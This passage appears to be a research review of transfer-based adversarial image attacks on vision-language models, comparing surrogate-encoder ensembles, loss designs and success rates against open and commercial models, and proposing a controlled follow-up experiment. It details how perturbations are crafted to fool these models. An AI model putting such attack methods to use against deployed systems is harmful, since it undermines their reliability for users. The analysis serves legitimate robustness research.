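| M-Attack | CLIP only | 17.3% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| M-Attack | Mixed | 24.2% | 79.7% | 69.6% | 33.0% | 51.6% |
| FOA-Attack | CLIP only | 20.0% | 72.3% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
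| FOA-Attack | Mixed | 32.7% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 42.4% | 58.1% |
| MPCAttack | Mixed | 32.5% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 63.3% |

The added surrogates raised FOA-Attack's mean by 9.5 points, almost two-thirds of MPCAttack's lead over FOA-Attack. Moving from there to MPCAttack raised it by another 5.3. When M-Attack is the starting point, the surrogates account for 7.5 points and the rest of MPCAttack for 11.7.

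How much the surrogates contribute also depends on the victim model. Against Qwen2.5-VL, FOA-Attack with the mixed surrogates did as well as MPCAttack, so MPCAttack's loss and captions seem to have added nothing there. Against GLM-4.1V, the mixed surrogates improved FOA-Attack by only 4 points, and MPCAttack scored another 16 points higher. In the untargeted setting, adding surrogates to M-Attack lowered its success rate against GLM-4.1V from 61.2% to 59.2%.

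That drop is too small to show that the extra encoders did harm. The paper reports results for MPCAttack's default settings twice, with a targeted mean of 63.3% in one table and 65.6% in another. Against GLM-4.1V, the two results are 58.2% and 62.9%. Differences of a few points on a single victim model, including both targeted gains from mixed surrogates against GLM-4.1V, could therefore be noise.

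Changing one constant can affect transfer as much as adding two encoders. In the second set of tests, raising ω from 1 to 2 with the same surrogates increased the targeted mean from 57.7% to 65.6%.

### Diversity or simply more encoders

The mixed ensemble in these tests has five encoders and the CLIP-only one has three, so some of the 9.5-point gain would probably have come from adding any two reasonable encoders. In X-Transfer, each doubling of the pool of contrastive encoders added roughly 4 to 5 points. At that rate, going from three encoders to five would add 3 or 4 points, which would leave more than half of the gain to be explained by the diversity of the encoders. This is only a rough guess, because X-Transfer is a different attack and measures success differently.

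Some of the gain against the victim InternVL3-8B may also come from similarity between its image encoder and that of a surrogate, InternVL3-1B. The two models belong to the same family, so their encoders may be identical or may have started from the same weights.

InternVL3-8B accounts for at most a small part of the improvement, since leaving it out changes the average little. Over the other three victims, FOA-Attack's mean rises from 40.7% to 49.3% and M-Attack's from 36.1% to 42.3%.

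It is also unclear how different the added surrogates are. DINOv2 learned without text, so it adds a different training objective. InternVL3-1B's encoder was trained with a language model, but if it began as a contrastive encoder, it may still share many of CLIP's weaknesses. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to FOA-Attack one at a time would show which provides the 9.5 points.

The same paper includes one comparison with X-Transfer, which uses a much larger pool of contrastive encoders. In untargeted attacks on captioned photographs from Flickr30K, X-Transfer succeeded 42.8% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 32.1% for MPCAttack. Over all four open victims, MPCAttack led by 64.0% to 43.6%. X-Transfer had the harder task because it uses one perturbation for every image and, in its original setting, a smaller budget. Its lead on Qwen2.5-VL despite these handicaps suggests that a large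 pool from one family can sometimes beat a small mixed ensemble.

### O-Attack keeps the three CLIP encoders

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks left most of what their CLIP encoders offered unused. Those attacks usually compare images at the encoder's last layer. Nie and colleagues used CKA to compare CLIP encoders with the encoders in two vision-language models and found that similarity did not peak at the last layer. This fits the earlier finding that attacks on DINO and MAE transferred less well from the last layer than from slightly earlier ones.

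O-Attack compares images at the last 15 layers of the ViT-g/14 and the last four layers of each smaller encoder. It also applies dropout, which randomly switches off some of an encoder's internal values at each step. Each encoder therefore varies slightly between steps, which makes the perturbation less likely to depend on one encoder's peculiarities. This is loosely equivalent to using many slightly different encoders instead of three, without adding another training objective.

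At each step the attack takes ten random crops of the altered image. For every pair of surrogate and crop, it computes an image score $r_v$, the cosine with the target image averaged over the chosen layers. It also computes a text score $r_t$, the cosine with a caption of the target minus the cosine with a caption of the original. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mu_v + \lambda_v\sigma_v^2 + \alpha\left(-\mu_t + \lambda_t\sigma_t^2\right)$$

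where μ is the mean of the scores over all pairs, σ² is their variance, and α and the two λ are weights. The variance terms penalise a perturbation that works very well on some surrogates and badly on others. Suppose three surrogates give image scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.06. With $\lambda_v$ = 1, this counts as 0.54, slightly worse than three scores of 0.55.

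The paper tests the attack on ten recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and on 14 other widely used models. All attacks use a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. Times are in seconds per image on one graphics card.

| Attack | Surrogates | Ten commercial models | 14 other models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Three CLIP | 36.2% | 49.1% | Not given |
| FOA-Attack | Three CLIP | 44.0% | 54.0% | 284 |
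| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP | 65.5% | 69.6% | 283 |
| MPCAttack | Three CLIP, InternVL3-1B, DINOv2 | 64.6% | 71.5% | 79 |
| O-Attack | Three CLIP | 77.1% | 81.7% | 245 |

O-Attack beat every other attack on all 24 victim models. With the same three types of encoder, it led FOA-Attack by 33 points on the commercial models, far more than the 9.5 points that mixed surrogates added to FOA-Attack on open models. An ensemble from one family had a lot of room for improvement.

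M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack, uses four CLIP encoders and nearly ties with MPCAttack on average. MPCAttack did better on 15 of the 24 victim models and M-Attack-V2 on nine. An ensemble with mixed training objectives therefore wasn't necessary to reach this level, though MPCAttack took less than a third of the time.

O-Attack's lead over MPCAttack shrinks a lot when the two use similar amounts of computation. On six of the commercial models, O-Attack succeeds 81.4% of the time with ten crops, compared with 69.7% for MPCAttack. With three crops, O-Attack takes 86 seconds, close to MPCAttack's 79, and its success rate drops to 71.7%. The three-crop results are all whole percentages, which suggests only 100 images per victim model, so a 2-point lead means little and the two attacks look about equally good. More computation doesn't guarantee success, since FOA-Attack takes longer than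 O-Attack and succeeds 46.2% of the time.

### Where O-Attack's gain comes from

Nie and colleagues also tested reduced versions of O-Attack on those six commercial models.

| Version | Mean success |
|---|---|
| M-Attack, for comparison | 39.7% |
| Consensus loss only | 59.8% |
| Consensus loss and text | 60.7% |
| Consensus loss, late layers and dropout, no text | 64.2% |
| Consensus loss, late layers and text, no dropout | 71.2% |
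| Full O-Attack | 81.4% |

The largest gain, about 20 points, comes before the attack uses late layers, text or dropout. Some of it may come from using more crops. M-Attack takes one crop per step, and O-Attack's results improve steadily as the number of crops rises from three to ten.

Adding text to the consensus loss alone raises O-Attack's success rate by less than a point, but adding it when the attack also uses late layers and dropout raises the rate by 17 points. The text scores come from CLIP's own text encoder, which contrastive pretraining provides and self-supervised pretraining does not, so DINOv2 could contribute only to the image scores. Without text, O-Attack's success rate was 64.2%, below MPCAttack's 69.7%, though the smaller number of images makes that gap uncertain.

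The number of surrogates still matters. Versions with one or two CLIP encoders succeeded 60.0% to 74.9% of the time, compared with 81.4% for three. Adding a fourth raised the rate only to 82.2%. The fourth was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION, and the ensemble already included OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The gain may have been small because additional CLIP encoders add little in general, or because this one was too similar to the others. Using DINOv2 as the fourth encoder would have directly tested the effect of diversity at a fixed ensemble size.

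O-Attack's default dropout schedule gave 81.4% on six victims that also appear in the main comparison, while three alternative schedules gave 72.7% to 75.8%. If the researchers chose the default because of these results, some of O-Attack's lead comes from tuning to the victims, and testing on other models would give a more reliable figure.

### The same surrogates with different attacks

Changing the attack while keeping the ensemble fixed is another way to judge how much the ensemble matters. Jia and colleagues did this for their 2026 version of FOA-Attack. They gave the older attacks all five of MPCAttack's surrogates and tested every attack on six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. M-Attack succeeded on 34.8% of images, the earlier FOA-Attack on 39.7%, M-Attack-V2 on 53.7%, MPCAttack on 58.9% and the 2026 FOA-Attack on 75.0%.

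That is a range of 40 points with the same mixture of objectives. In tests on 100 images, the new attack scored 18 points lower without its brightness and colour changes, and 16 points lower without its image-patch matching. Removing either one had a larger effect than the extra surrogates had on M-Attack or FOA-Attack in the MPCAttack study.

The attacks ranked in the same order on newer victim models. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five more commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The new attack averaged 66.7%, MPCAttack 45.2% and M-Attack-V2 41.7%.

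Judging by the references in the O-Attack paper, this study and the O-Attack study share three commercial models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nie and colleagues ran M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 with CLIP encoders only, while Jia and colleagues ran them with the mixed ensemble. Both studies ran MPCAttack with the mixed ensemble, so it can serve as a rough control. The table gives the mean success rates on the three models.

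| Attack | O-Attack study | Jia and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 36.7% (three CLIP) | 31.9% (mixed) | −4.8 |
| FOA-Attack | 44.5% (three CLIP) | 37.1% (mixed) | −7.4 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 63.2% (four CLIP) | 50.6% (mixed) | −12.6 |
| MPCAttack | 65.9% (mixed) | 56.2% (mixed) | −9.7 |

With the same surrogates, MPCAttack scored about 10 points lower in the second study, so that study's conditions were probably harsher. M-Attack's score fell by 5 points less than MPCAttack's, and FOA-Attack's fell by 2 points less, which suggests that the added encoders helped slightly. M-Attack-V2's score fell by 3 points more than MPCAttack's, so replacing one of its CLIP encoders with InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 doesn't seem to have helped.

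If the harsher conditions cut every success rate by the same proportion instead of the same number of points, even the benefits for M-Attack and FOA-Attack disappear. The studies may also differ in their target images, prompts and judges, so this comparison is weak evidence. Still, it does not show the gains of 7.5 and 9.5 points that M-Attack and FOA-Attack made on open models.

In the O-Attack study, MPCAttack beat M-Attack-V2 by 11 points on Gemini 3.1. When Jia and colleagues gave both attacks the same surrogates, the lead grew to 17 points, so something about MPCAttack other than its use of DINOv2 or InternVL3-1B, perhaps its use of captions, must explain the result.

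The same problem affects claims about defences. In the MPCAttack study, MPCAttack kept 61% of its targeted success after DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, while FOA-Attack kept 36%. Mixing objectives could make perturbations harder to remove. But in the study by Jia and colleagues, attacks with identical surrogates also kept different shares of their success across six other defences, from 67% for M-Attack-V2 to 80% for the new attack.

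The starting point of an attack also affects transfer. Shahgir and colleagues ran three attacks on one fixed ensemble of two CLIP encoders and DINOv2. They trained a generator to produce an initial perturbation, which each attack then improved. Compared with a random start, this raised the success rate of MPCAttack by 11.4 points and that of M-Attack-V2 by 15.3, averaged over six open victims. The gain was 7.4 points for PRAFAttack, which also uses intermediate layers. With the generated start, PRAFAttack succeeded on 63.4% of images after 50 steps, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from a random start.

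Shahgir and colleagues also note that success can keep rising after 1,000 steps. A comparison at 300 steps may therefore favour the ensemble on which the attack progresses faster, even if another would eventually do better.

### The missing experiment

In the MPCAttack study, FOA-Attack reached 48.6% with three contrastive encoders and 58.1% with the mixed ensemble. The simplest useful follow-up would be to run FOA-Attack with five contrastive encoders on the same images and victim models, which the study did not do. A result near 58% would mean that ensemble size explains the gain. A result near 50% would suggest that the gain comes from the particular encoders added, but it would not show that their training objectives are the reason, because those encoders also differ from CLIP in size and training data.

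A fuller test would compare pairs. Take two contrastive encoders, C₁ and C₂, and two self-supervised encoders, D₁ and D₂, with C₁ the same size as D₁ and C₂ the same size as D₂. Let S be the success rate of a pair on a given victim. The benefit of mixing is then

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(C_1,D_2)+S(C_2,D_1)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(C_1,C_2)+S(D_1,D_2)\big]$$

Each encoder appears once on each side of the minus sign, so a generally strong encoder can't make B positive on its own. Suppose the contrastive pair succeeds 50% of the time, the self-supervised pair 20% and the mixed pairs 45%. B is 10 points, so the two kinds of encoder complement each other, but an attacker should still use the contrastive pair because it succeeds more often than the mixed ones. "Diversity helps" can mean that mixed pairs beat the average of the two unmixed pairs or that they beat the better one, and in this example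 only the first is true.

Fan and colleagues trained CLIP, DINO and MAE encoders in several sizes on the same web images, so these encoders would suit this test well. Adding one of their ImageNet-trained DINO models would then show whether different data can make an ensemble more effective the way different objectives can.

The attack should use the same loss on every ensemble, and that loss shouldn't use text, since only the contrastive encoders could benefit from text. Repeating the test with a second loss, on intermediate layers, would help show whether a difference comes from the encoders or the attack. Each ensemble should get the same amount of tuning, on victim models left out of the final test.

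Comparing ensembles at equal compute requires counting the computation in each step as well as the number of steps. One pass through a ViT-g/14 takes far more computation than one through a ViT-B/32, and ten crops take about ten times as much as one. The fairest report would plot each ensemble's success against total computation until the curves flatten.

No victim should contain a surrogate's encoder or a retrained version of it, which rules out pairing InternVL3-1B with InternVL3-8B unless their encoders prove unrelated. Avoiding exact matches is not quite enough. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations on a CLIP transformer from images with almost no content, such as the average of a whole dataset, and then added them to real photographs.

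The perturbations remained more effective against a convolutional CLIP than against ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models with a different design. Since the starting images had no particular content, the perturbations probably reflected traits specific to the CLIP family. If all the victim models contained CLIP relatives, the results would overstate how well a contrastive ensemble transfers.

The victims should therefore include models built on CLIP, models built on DINO and models whose encoders belong to neither family. The two copies of LLaVA that Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained could serve as the first two kinds. Tests on commercial models would show whether the result matters in practice, but they are unsuitable for finding its cause because the models' encoders are undisclosed.

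The test would also need several ensembles of each type, because one unusually good DINO model could make mixing look better than it is. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% is accurate to about 3 points either way, but that margin doesn't include how much the result would change with different encoders.

The main theoretical argument for mixing is that encoders from one family share errors which averaging can't remove. If that is right, the benefit of mixing should grow with the size of the ensemble. Repeating the comparison with two, four and eight encoders would test this. If the benefit stays the same or shrinks, shared errors are probably not what limits the large contrastive ensembles.
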